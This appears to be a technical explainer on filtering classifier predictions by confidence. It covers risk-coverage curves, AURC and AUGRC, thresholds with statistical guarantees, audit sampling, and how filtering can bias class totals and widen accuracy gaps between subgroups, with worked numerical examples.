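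Entropy and dominance have a similar problem as measures of explainability. An explanation of a prediction normally identifies what in the input led to it, but these two measures depend only on the outputs. Suppose two models both give "They finally fixed the bus shelter, a year late" a 0.66 probability of being negative, one because of "late" and the other because of "finally". If their remaining probabilities also match, the models have the same entropy and dominance. Deleting "late" and running both models again would tell them apart, and RGE is based on that kind of comparison.

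A clearer profile is also not always a better description. If Reddit users really are split over a topic, a mean profile with high entropy describes them correctly. In the battery example, a threshold of 0.9 made the description worse because it left only the positive mention.

### What the higher threshold costs

In a trade-off, one thing gets worse as another gets better. On the Reddit study's chart, only the number of topics left after filtering gets worse. In their conclusion, Stracqualursi and Agati describe the result as a trade-off "between coverage and decisional clarity", which is a much better description than a trade-off between explainability and robustness.

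The "trade-off" would follow from the definitions, regardless of the model's behavior, if someone defended the original name by defining robustness as closeness to the unfiltered result. Clarity would rise with the threshold while closeness fell, but both would measure the same change. If filtering lowers a topic's entropy from 0.9 to 0.7, the drop of 0.2 is both the gain in clarity and the loss of closeness.

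Perturbation robustness might even improve among the retained predictions. With two classes, the label changes when the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), cross zero. A prediction at 0.6 is 0.41 from that point and a prediction at 0.9 is 2.20 from it, so the more confident prediction needs a larger change in log-odds to switch labels. How much the input must change to produce that shift depends on how steeply the model's score responds to the input, which can't be determined from confidence.

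### The practical case for the Reddit method

Whatever the method is called, entropy and dominance need only one run of the model and work with any classifier that returns class probabilities. Popular explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, often run the model on thousands of altered copies of the input. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) used 5,000 copies per case for LIME.

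Besides checking a model before paying for labels, Stracqualursi and Agati suggest using these measures to choose which texts people should label first and to watch for changes after deployment. A topic with high entropy is a sensible place to start labelling, whether the cause is the model or the users. The bootstrap also shows when a topic's figures rest on very few mentions. A cheap, rough indicator can be good enough for these two purposes.

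Some researchers also argue that uncertainty can itself be an explanation. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of similar training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from classes that overlap. They handle a prediction in one of three ways:

- If epistemic uncertainty is high, they withhold the usual explanation and report that the model lacks data.
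- If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, they show a counterfactual, which in their method is the most similar training example with a different label.
- If both are low, they list the features that contributed most.

This supports the general idea behind the Reddit study, but Zhu and colleagues also give the user a reason for the uncertainty, which a single set of class probabilities generally can't do. A comment may get 0.5 for positive and 0.5 for negative because it is mixed, or because the training data contained nothing like it.

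### When explanations and robustness improve together

Researchers who altered the inputs directly found several cases in which better explanations and greater robustness went together. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, the 2020 comparison of a confidence check with a concept check, is the most relevant to filtering. For each pair of classes, the researchers defined a concept as whatever those two classes share and the others lack. Ten classes give 45 concepts, and each class has nine of them. An extra layer of the network learns to detect the concepts, and on the ten-class data sets a prediction passes only if the layer finds exactly the nine concepts of the predicted class.

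On CIFAR-10, 91% of predictions passed the test. They were 93% accurate, compared with 48% for those that failed. When a threshold on calibrated confidence was set to accept as many predictions, those it accepted were about as accurate, but the threshold was far easier to attack. This table gives the average change to an image, measured as the distance between its original and altered pixel values. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

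| What the attacker had to achieve | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Change the label and pass the confidence check | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Change the label and pass the concept check | 5.31 | 3.16 |

On CIFAR-10, the confidence check increased the change an attacker needed to make by only 0.04. An attacker who could change the label could therefore also give the wrong label high confidence with almost no extra effort. Passing the concept check took a change about 15 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 6 times as large on Fashion-MNIST. People spotted these altered images 85% of the time, compared with 50% when the attacker changed only the label.

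On CIFAR-100, the concept check caught only about half of the attacks aimed at the label alone, and the size of the necessary change varied enormously between images. People may also be unable to recognise the concepts, so passing the check doesn't guarantee a readable explanation.

Mikriukov and colleagues come closest to testing what filtering does to explanations. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and used SHAP to rank the features behind each prediction. They added noise to the inputs and used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, to compare the rankings before and after. They measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the trees' predictions varied, and set aside the most uncertain half of the cases.

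| Data | Average τ, all cases | Average τ, least uncertain half | Share of that half with τ of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.740 | 0.777 | 73.5% |
| Types of dry bean | 0.821 | 0.937 | 99.6% |
| Varieties of rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 100% |

Removing uncertain cases left explanations that were both higher in quality and more stable when the inputs changed, but it reduced coverage. The discarded half contained about 40% of all the stable explanations.

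The explanations for the less uncertain cases were also more faithful, meaning they were better at identifying features the model relied on. When the researchers replaced the top-ranked features with typical values, the predictions changed more for those cases than for the uncertain ones.

The gains were smallest for wine, where the labels come from subjective ratings and much of the uncertainty is noise in the data. With a neural network and LIME instead of the random forest and SHAP, setting aside the uncertain half of the wine cases lowered the average τ from 0.747 to 0.725.

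These results may not hold for a threshold on the top probability. If every tree in a forest gives a case a probability of 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is zero because the trees agree, but the confidence is as low as it can be. The Reddit test would discard that case, while Mikriukov and colleagues would keep it.

### When they conflict

The clearest conflict is between a short explanation and one that guarantees high confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) studies abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the predicted class whatever values the other features take. This is a strong form of robustness, but it covers only the label, and the confidence can fall almost to 0.5 as the other features change.

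In one of their examples, from a data set of census records, a model assigned a person to a class with a confidence of 0.98. Five facts about the person guaranteed the class, but only with a confidence of at least 0.51. A different set of six facts guaranteed at least 0.89. The prediction would pass a filter at 0.95, even though the five-fact explanation also fits people about whom the model is nearly undecided.

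The researchers find the guaranteed confidence by searching every combination of the remaining features for the one that brings the model's score closest to the boundary between the classes. They can also set a minimum score in advance. The method starts with all the facts about a case and tries dropping each one in turn, keeping any fact whose removal would let the score fall below the minimum. This table shows averages for predictions of the positive class. The stricter explanations had to guarantee at least 75% of the case's original score, measured before conversion to a probability.

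| Data (number of features) | Confidence of the predictions | Ordinary explanation | Stricter explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 with 3.5 facts | 0.81 with 5.3 facts |
| Census records (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 with 4.9 facts | 0.84 with 6.7 facts |
| Mushrooms (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 with 3.3 facts | 0.99 with 8.0 facts |
| Spam email (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 with 13.3 facts | 0.89 with 19.1 facts |

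A stronger guarantee usually needs more facts, which makes the explanation harder to understand. But Chagas and colleagues found an equally short explanation with a stronger guarantee in 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the data set and class.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it fail, has more mixed effects. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, examined how it changes a network's saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images from 4.8% to 54.3%, but lowered it on ordinary images from 90.9% to 80.5%. The maps concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added noise to the images.

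One measure of the explanations, relative output stability, got worse. It divides the change in an explanation map by the change in the model's raw scores, and lower values are better. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 2.33 to 2.55 for the simplest kind of map. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, because the maps can change even when the scores barely do. But part of the rise may occur because adversarial training makes the scores less sensitive to small changes in the image. Dividing by a smaller change in the scores gives a larger ratio even if the maps are no less steady.

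The researchers recovered some of the loss by blurring the signals inside the network during training. On Fashion-MNIST, relative output stability had worsened from 11.03 to 13.12, and blurring lowered it to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was only 0.01. The researchers also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate the maps from 1 to 5.

| Training | Enough information to understand the decision | Trust in the classification |
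|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 |

These viewers found the more robust networks' explanations better. The best-supported trade-off in the study is between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% with both adversarial training and blurring.

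The perturbation can also affect whether robustness and explainability conflict. Chen and colleagues averaged RGR over increasing amounts of perturbation and RGE over increasing amounts of blurring. Their quantum model is a neural network in which a simulated quantum circuit replaces one layer.

| Model | RGR with noise | RGR with rotation and shifting | RGE with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum model | 0.941 | 0.916 | 0.688 |
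| Support vector machine | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.709 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.936 | 0.925 | 0.700 |
| Random forest | 0.889 | 0.924 | 0.713 |
| Linear model | 0.833 | 0.894 | 0.648 |

With noise, the quantum model was the most robust but came fourth on explainability, while the random forest showed the reverse. With rotation and shifting, the conflict largely disappeared, because the same three models led on both measures and the quantum and linear models came fourth and fifth. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, and the top three differed very little with noise.

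Chen and colleagues also count a high RGE as good, because it means that the predictions stay largely the same when the most relevant parts of the image are blurred. By that standard, explainability is a kind of robustness, so it is unsurprising that the two often rise together. An analyst who wants the highlighted regions to account for the prediction would expect blurring them to change it, and would prefer a low RGE.

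A positive correlation between the estimated metrics is not evidence that the two properties go together either. Sokolov and colleagues resampled 300 loan applications 2,000 times and calculated RGE and RGR for each resample. The correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, depending on the model and how they generated the perturbations. But each model stayed the same throughout, so the correlation shows only that the same applications tended to push both estimates in the same direction. Finding out whether more explainable models are more robust requires comparing many models.

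## Measuring errors among the retained predictions

An analyst with a sample of true labels can check whether the discarded predictions are worse than the retained ones, and can count the errors that remain at each threshold.

### The risk-coverage curve

Plotting selective risk, the error rate among the retained predictions, against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose people check ten predictions and find that the second most confident and the two least confident are wrong. The first row of this table covers only the most confident prediction, and each later row adds the next most confident one.

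| Predictions kept | Newest prediction | Errors kept | Selective risk | Selective risk if the errors ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6 | Right | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 7 | Right | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 8 | Right | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 9 | Wrong | 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
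| 10 | Wrong | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The curve always ends at the overall error rate, here 30%, because the ranking makes no difference once every prediction is kept. If the confidence score is good, selective risk falls steadily as coverage falls. In this example, it falls to 12.5% at 80% coverage, but a stricter threshold that keeps only two predictions raises it to 50%. The low-coverage end of any curve is similarly noisy because each point there depends on very few predictions.

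### Two ways to average the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks at all coverage levels. For the ten predictions it is 2.24 ÷ 10, or about 0.224. The best possible ranking, with the three errors last, would give 0.065. A confidence score unrelated to correctness would give 0.30 on average, the same as the overall error rate. This ranking therefore achieves about a third of the possible reduction from 0.30 to 0.065.

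Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives confident errors too much weight. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of retained errors by the total number of cases, including the discarded ones. In the example, generalised risk is 0 in the first row, 0.1 in the next seven, then 0.2 and 0.3. Its average, the AUGRC, is 0.12; it would be 0.06 if the errors ranked last.

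The two measures differ in how much a single error adds:

| Rank of the error | Adds to AURC | Adds to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10 (least confident) | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Both measures count the error at rank 2 in nine of the ten rows. AURC divides it by the number of predictions kept in each row, so the error adds a tenth of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 to the score. AUGRC divides it by ten in every row. An error on the most confident prediction therefore adds about 29 times as much to AURC as an error on the least confident one, but only ten times as much to AUGRC.

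This difference grows with the size of the collection. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that, as the collection grows, the weight of an error in AURC approaches −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of predictions that are no more confident than the erroneous one. This limiting weight averages 1 but has no upper bound. It is 4.6 for an error at the edge of the most confident 1% of predictions and 6.9 at the edge of the most confident 0.1%. In AUGRC, the weight rises linearly with G and never exceeds twice its average.

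AUGRC is also easier to interpret. The error at rank 2 is above six correct predictions, so six pairs are in the wrong order. Dividing 6 by 10² gives 0.06, which is exactly the difference between the actual AUGRC and that of a perfect ranking.

Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 where AURC ranked the worse of two methods higher. The other method had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking, but a few of its 446 errors were among its most confident predictions. The images for those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. An analyst who finds a very confident "error" should therefore recheck the human label before counting it against the classifier. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three of 13 confidence scores ranked highest on five of six data sets.

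Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a reasonable defence of AURC in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, where they train language models to lower it. They consider its heavy weight on confident predictions sensible because those predictions remain as the threshold rises.

Selective risk is the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong, which matters to a patient whose scan a system has already accepted. Generalised risk is the chance that a new case will be both accepted and misclassified, so it suits comparisons of whole systems. For a filtering test, the selective risk at the tested thresholds is usually more useful than either area, because the reported totals are calculated at those thresholds.

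Neither area distinguishes between types of error. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two networks to sort 917 images of cervical cells into normal and abnormal. Averaging the two networks' probabilities halved the AURC of the better network, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, although it made calibration worse. The combined model could keep 72.8% of the images before its first error, compared with 18.3% for the better network alone. But it missed 14 abnormal cells, four more than the better network, and in cancer screening a missed abnormality is the more serious error.

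### The distance to a perfect ranking

Even a perfect ranking can't remove every error at high coverage. If a classifier has accuracy a on the full set, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is

best accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this bound the selective-classification gap. Seven of the ten predictions are correct, so a perfect ranking would keep only correct predictions at 50% coverage. The actual ranking is 80% accurate at that coverage, which makes the gap 20 percentage points. At 80% coverage the gap is zero, because any eight predictions must include at least one of the three errors and the actual ranking includes only one. The average gap over all coverage levels is the actual AURC minus the best possible AURC, 0.224 − 0.065 = 0.159.

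Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to several causes, four of which an analyst can do something about:

- **Label noise.** Some cases have no predictable answer. If every case had a 70% chance of being labelled correctly and nothing in the input showed which ones would go wrong, the gap at 50% coverage would be about 30 points for any confidence score. Repeated labelling helps if the noise comes from careless annotators.
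- **A weak model.** The classifier gets cases wrong that a better one would get right from the same input. The remedy is a stronger model.
- **Bad ranking.** The confidence score places predictions that are likely to be wrong above ones that are likely to be right. Ensembles can help, while ordinary recalibration rarely changes the order.
- **A small sample.** The measured gap differs from the true one by chance. Halving this error takes about four times as many labels.

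Another term covers imperfect training and changes in the data after training. The sum of the terms is meant as an upper limit on the gap, and one improvement can reduce several terms at once. The formula for a weak model needs a correction because, in the two-class case, the printed version is zero for a model that always answers "positive", even if that answer is right only 10% of the time. Using the difference between the best achievable accuracy and the model's own accuracy on the accepted cases fixes the problem.

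### Thresholds that keep the error rate below a target

Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) warn in *When should we trust the annotation?* that selective risk can exceed its target on new data if the threshold is simply the lowest one at which the error rate in a labelled sample meets that target. This method ignores chance variation in the sample. Searching over many thresholds makes the problem worse because it favours those where the sample happened to contain few errors.

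Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for both problems. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Sort the m labelled cases by confidence, and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases above the threshold, and calculate an upper limit on the true selective risk.
3. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat about log₂ m times, halving the range each time.

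The upper limit b is the error rate at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only δ. If the sample has k errors among n retained cases, b is the solution of

Σⱼ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 59 retained cases without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

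Searching for the threshold makes the requirement stricter. With 200 labelled cases, the algorithm tries eight thresholds, so each gets only an eighth of the allowed 5% chance of failure. The analyst would then need 99 retained cases without an error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to set thresholds and another 5,000 to test them, with δ = 0.001.

| Target risk | Error rate on the images that set the threshold | Error rate on the test images | Test coverage |
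|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.54% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The algorithm required an error rate somewhat below the target on the first set of images, and this margin kept the test error rate from exceeding the target. Jürgens and colleagues applied the same algorithm to a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra. They keep the rejected identifications as lower-confidence candidates that an expert can check.

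Conformal risk control, a newer family of methods, uses labelled cases to limit an average loss. The original version chooses a threshold at which the average loss stays below the target even after adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. It works only if a stricter threshold can never increase the loss. Selective risk does not meet this condition. In the example of ten predictions, keeping two instead of eight raises the selective risk from 12.5% to 50%.

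Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to such cases by measuring how much the chosen threshold depends on any one labelled case. For a target error rate α and n labelled cases, the guarantee is

accuracy among accepted cases ≥ 1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one case is removed, and E[K] is its average. If the target is 10%, the sample has 1,000 cases and E[K] is 3, the last term is about half a percentage point. The analyst estimates the correction by resampling the labelled cases.

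Angelopoulos tested the method on ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 labelled examples and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points, and applying it raised accuracy from very slightly below 90% to slightly above. An older method, Learn-then-Test, was much more conservative.

Learn-then-Test is more conservative because its guarantee is stronger. It was set up so that at least 90% of possible labelled samples would give a threshold that meets the target. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the target is met on average over all possible samples, so the threshold from one particular sample may miss it. An analyst who wants to state a probability that selective risk is below 5% needs Learn-then-Test or Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm.

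*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a similar choice for language models that answer questions. The COIN method sets the threshold using upper confidence limits. The LEC method instead constrains the expected errors, which makes the threshold less conservative.

The analyst also has to decide whether to limit the error rate among accepted cases or the total number of errors. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, provide methods for both, which also handle losses that vary in size, such as the cost of following up a useless drug candidate. Suppose 10,000 cases arrive and the limit is 1%. A limit on total risk allows 100 expected errors, even if the system accepts only 200 cases and gets half of them wrong. A limit on risk per accepted case allows about two errors among those 200. Bai and Jin recommend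 limiting the total when there is a fixed budget for losses, and limiting the risk per accepted case when every accepted case should be low-risk.

All these guarantees assume that the labelled cases resemble the new ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv require independent draws from the same source. Conformal methods usually need only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled and new cases together would not change their joint probabilities. If the classifier is applied to this year's comments, labelled comments from last year may not meet either condition. The analyst must also fix the classifier and the confidence score without using the labelled sample, and the human labels must be correct. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the accepted cases as a whole, so the error rate within a particular group of them can be higher.

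### Auditing the kept and discarded cases

For a filtering test, a modest audit is usually more useful than a guaranteed threshold, because the analyst needs to know about the discarded predictions too. A good audit has five steps:

1. Fix the threshold before anyone checks a label.
2. Draw separate random samples from the kept and discarded cases.
3. Have two people label each case without seeing the classifier's label or confidence, and let a third settle disagreements.
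4. Calculate the error rate and its interval in each group.
5. Record which wrong label the classifier gave, as well as the fact that it was wrong.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 comments, where filtering to 80% coverage raised the negative share from 60% to 62%. Suppose the reviewers check 200 kept and 200 discarded comments and get these results:

| | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the group | 8,000 | 2,000 |
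| Comments checked | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong labels | 16 | 70 |
| Error rate | 8% | 35% |
| 95% interval | 5.0% to 12.6% | 28.7% to 41.8% |
| Wrongly labelled negative | 12 | 20 |
| Negative, but given another label | 4 | 50 |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" calculation when errors are rare. The intervals are far apart, so the confidence score does separate better predictions from worse ones. With δ = 0.05, Geifman and El-Yaniv's upper limit on the error rate among the kept comments is about 12%.

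To estimate the overall error rate, the analyst must weight each group's error rate by its share of all comments: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 35% = 13.4%, with an interval of about 10% to 17%. Pooling the 400 checks without weights would give 21.5%, which is too high because the audit checked a larger fraction of the discarded comments. Checking about 280 kept and 120 discarded comments would give the most precise overall estimate, but would narrow the margin of error only from 3.3 to 3.1 points. The equal split gives a more precise estimate of the error rate among discarded comments.

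The sample size needed depends on the question. With 50 checks per group, four errors among the kept comments would give an interval of 3% to 19% for their error rate, which is only enough to tell a good group from a terrible one. Estimating that rate to within two percentage points would take about 700 checks of kept comments. These numbers would be nearly the same for a collection of ten million comments.

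In the study of education grants, reviewers rejected 11 of 150 high-confidence labels. The same formula puts the error rate between 4% and 13%.

### Liver scans at 80% coverage

*Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a good real example because it reports results for both the kept and discarded cases. The researchers trained five versions of a model on different parts of the data to detect from CT scans whether bowel cancer had spread to the liver. They averaged the five versions' probabilities to get a prediction and used the variance between the five as the measure of uncertainty. The test set had 930 patients.

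They then separated the 20% of patients with the most uncertain predictions from the rest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on patients with metastases and its accuracy on patients without them. AUC measures how well the predicted probabilities rank patients with metastases above the others.

| | Balanced accuracy (95% interval) | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.83 (0.80 to 0.85) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) |
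| Most certain 80% | 0.86 (0.83 to 0.88) | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) |
| Most uncertain 20% | 0.51 (0.50 to 0.53) | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.81) |

Mali and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty measure separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones. Accuracy among the kept patients rose by only 0.03, which would be unimpressive on its own. The discarded patients provide much stronger evidence, since accuracy among them was 0.51 and a coin toss would score 0.50.

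The model probably gave nearly all of the roughly 186 uncertain patients, whose predictions were discarded, the same label. That would produce a balanced accuracy of about 0.50 with a narrow interval, and the interval here is only 0.01 or 0.02 either way. A random mix of labels would also score about 0.50, but with an interval of about 0.07 either way. The AUC of 0.74 supports this interpretation, because it shows that the probabilities still contained useful information. Almost all the uncertain patients apparently fell on one side of the model's cut-off for a positive label, 0.4369, so a different cut-off for this group might have recovered some correct diagnoses.

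### Why fewer errors may not give a better total

Lower selective risk doesn't guarantee a more accurate total, because a total depends on the direction of the errors and on which cases remain. For a class share, the error after filtering has two parts:

filtered share − true share of all cases = (wrongly included − wrongly left out) ÷ kept + (true share of kept cases − true share of all cases)

"Wrongly included" counts the kept cases that have the class label but belong to another class, and "wrongly left out" counts the kept cases that belong to the class but have another label. Selective risk, the share of kept labels that are wrong, limits only the first part of the error, which comes from these mislabeled cases. If 8% of the kept labels are wrong, the class's estimated share of the kept cases can be off by at most 8 points. The second part is the difference between the class's true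 share of the kept cases and its true share of all cases, so it can be large even if every kept label is right.

In the audit example, suppose the proportions in the samples hold for the whole collection. Among the kept comments, 62% are labeled negative, but 6% are wrongly labeled negative and 2% are negative comments with another label, so 58% are really negative. Among the discarded comments, the same calculation gives 52% − 10% + 25% = 67%. The true share of negative comments in the full collection is therefore 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 67% = 59.8%.

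| | Error rate | Negative share | Distance from 59.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 13.4% | 60% | 0.2 points |
| Kept comments | 8% | 62% | 2.2 points |

Filtering removed a large part of the errors but moved the total further from the true value. Before filtering, the errors nearly cancelled out, and the filter discarded many of the comments whose errors had offset those in the kept group. An audit of 400 comments could not establish this firmly, because its estimate of 59.8% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Still, the example shows why the reviewers should record the direction of each error.

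The earlier classifier that labelled all 1,000 comments correctly is the extreme case. Its selective risk was zero at every threshold, but filtering still cut the share of neutral comments by more than a third.

Errors also cancelled in the two medical studies. In the cervical-cell images, the combined model missed more abnormal cells than the single network but would give a more accurate count, 672 against 686, when the true number was 675. The liver model mislabelled 163 of the 930 patients (17.5%). Because 91 of these errors were false alarms and 72 were missed cases, it reported metastases in 429 patients when 410 had them, a difference of only two percentage points.

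Filtering the liver patients could have distorted that total. The share of positive labels would have fallen from 46% to 33% if all 186 uncertain patients had received a positive label, or risen to 58% if all had received a negative one. The true share was 44%, so either result would have been much further off than the unfiltered 46%, even though the kept predictions were more accurate.

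## Rare classes, subgroups and shifted data

Filtering can lower the overall error rate while removing most of the cases in one class or making results worse for one group of people. An analyst who looks only at the totals will miss both.

### Rare classes

Classifiers are often less certain about rare classes because they have fewer training examples of them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) trained a network to predict which of 27 proteins binds to a given stretch of RNA. They had 7,354 training sequences for the most common protein, MBNL1, and 148 for the rarest, PAPD5.

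Their network was Bayesian, so it learned a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. They ran it repeatedly with different weights drawn from those ranges and averaged the outputs to get the prediction. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability across runs, and the filter kept predictions that scored below 0.1.

The filter kept 65% of the positive sequences, meaning those known to bind one of the proteins. Average precision, which measures how well the model ranks a protein's real binding sites above other sequences, rose from 0.20 to 0.22 on average and improved for 20 of the 27 proteins. The fraction kept ranged from 50% to 85%:

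| Protein | Training sequences | Positive test sequences | Kept | Average precision before | Average precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBNL1 | 7,354 | 1,119 | 85% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FUS | 3,740 | 540 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| PUM2 | 1,734 | 274 | 68% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| LIN28A | 1,229 | 187 | 51% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| QKI | 703 | 90 | 63% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| EIF3A | 314 | 37 | 73% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
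| PAPD5 | 148 | 24 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The filter kept an average of 57% of sequences for the five proteins with the least training data and 68% for the five with the most. Much of the difference comes from MBNL1, as the other four proteins in the larger-data group average 64%. Across all 27 proteins, the correlation between training size and the fraction kept was 0.31, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). How easy a protein is to recognise seems to matter too. QKI binds to a distinctive sequence pattern, and the filter kept a larger fraction of its sequences than of FUS's, although FUS had five times as much training data.

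Even this mild imbalance raises MBNL1's share of the positive test sequences from 16.5% before filtering to about 21.7% after it. These percentages are calculated from the published counts.

These retention rates are for sequences grouped by their true protein. An analyst without true labels can only group them by predicted label, which can give different rates. Among the sequences predicted to be PAPD5, the median uncertainty was 0.22, so the filter discarded more than half of them. It kept half of the real PAPD5 sequences, but the very low average precision suggests that the classifier labelled many of those as another protein.

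The choice of uncertainty score also affects how much of a rare class a filter removes. In a separate experiment, Saran and colleagues classified blood cells and cut the training examples of one type, erythroblasts, from 2,673 to 587. Typical uncertainty about that type rose almost fiftyfold for a Bayesian network and roughly doubled for an ensemble of ten networks. It didn't change for a third method, which switches off random parts of one network at prediction time. All three methods were at least 95% accurate, so filters based on them could treat a rare class differently even when their accuracy is similar.

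Saran and colleagues recommend either setting a threshold for each class or publishing the fraction kept in each class. Publishing the fractions is better for a filtering test, because separate thresholds can artificially keep the class shares steady.

### Groups within the data

A group can include examples from several classes, such as comments written in a dialect or patients from one clinic. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that raising the threshold can widen the accuracy gap between groups and even lower accuracy in one of them.

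They explain this with a signed margin, which is a prediction's confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. For two classes, they calculate confidence from the top probability p as ½ × ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1.47 at p = 0.95. A threshold of 0.8 on p therefore removes all margins between −0.69 and +0.69, leaving confident mistakes below that range and confident correct predictions above it.

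Suppose a classifier labels 900 comments in standard English and 100 in a dialect:

| | Wrong, 0.8 or above | Wrong, below 0.8 | Right, below 0.8 | Right, 0.8 or above | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 18 | 72 | 180 | 630 | 90% | 97.2% |
| Dialect | 24 | 16 | 30 | 30 | 60% | 55.6% |
| Both | 42 | 88 | 210 | 660 | 87% | 94.0% |

Overall accuracy rises by 7 points, but accuracy on the dialect falls by more than 4 points, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to about 42. A group's accuracy rises only if the filter keeps a larger fraction of its correct labels than of its incorrect ones. In the dialect group, the filter keeps 50% of the correct labels and 60% of the incorrect ones.

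Jones and colleagues compare each real filter with an imaginary one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. In this example, the imaginary filter would keep 660 of the 870 right labels and 42 of the 130 wrong ones. Accuracy on the dialect would be about 78%, and the gap would shrink to less than 18 points. The dialect group's lower starting accuracy therefore did not make the widening unavoidable.

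Starting accuracy still matters a great deal. Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter removes everything between −1 and +1, which corresponds to a probability threshold of 0.88:

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

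With this shape, filtering raises accuracy for any group that starts above 50% and lowers it for any group that starts below. Jones and colleagues prove a more general result for symmetric margin distributions. Real distributions are often lopsided, as in the dialect example, where accuracy fell even though it started at 60%.

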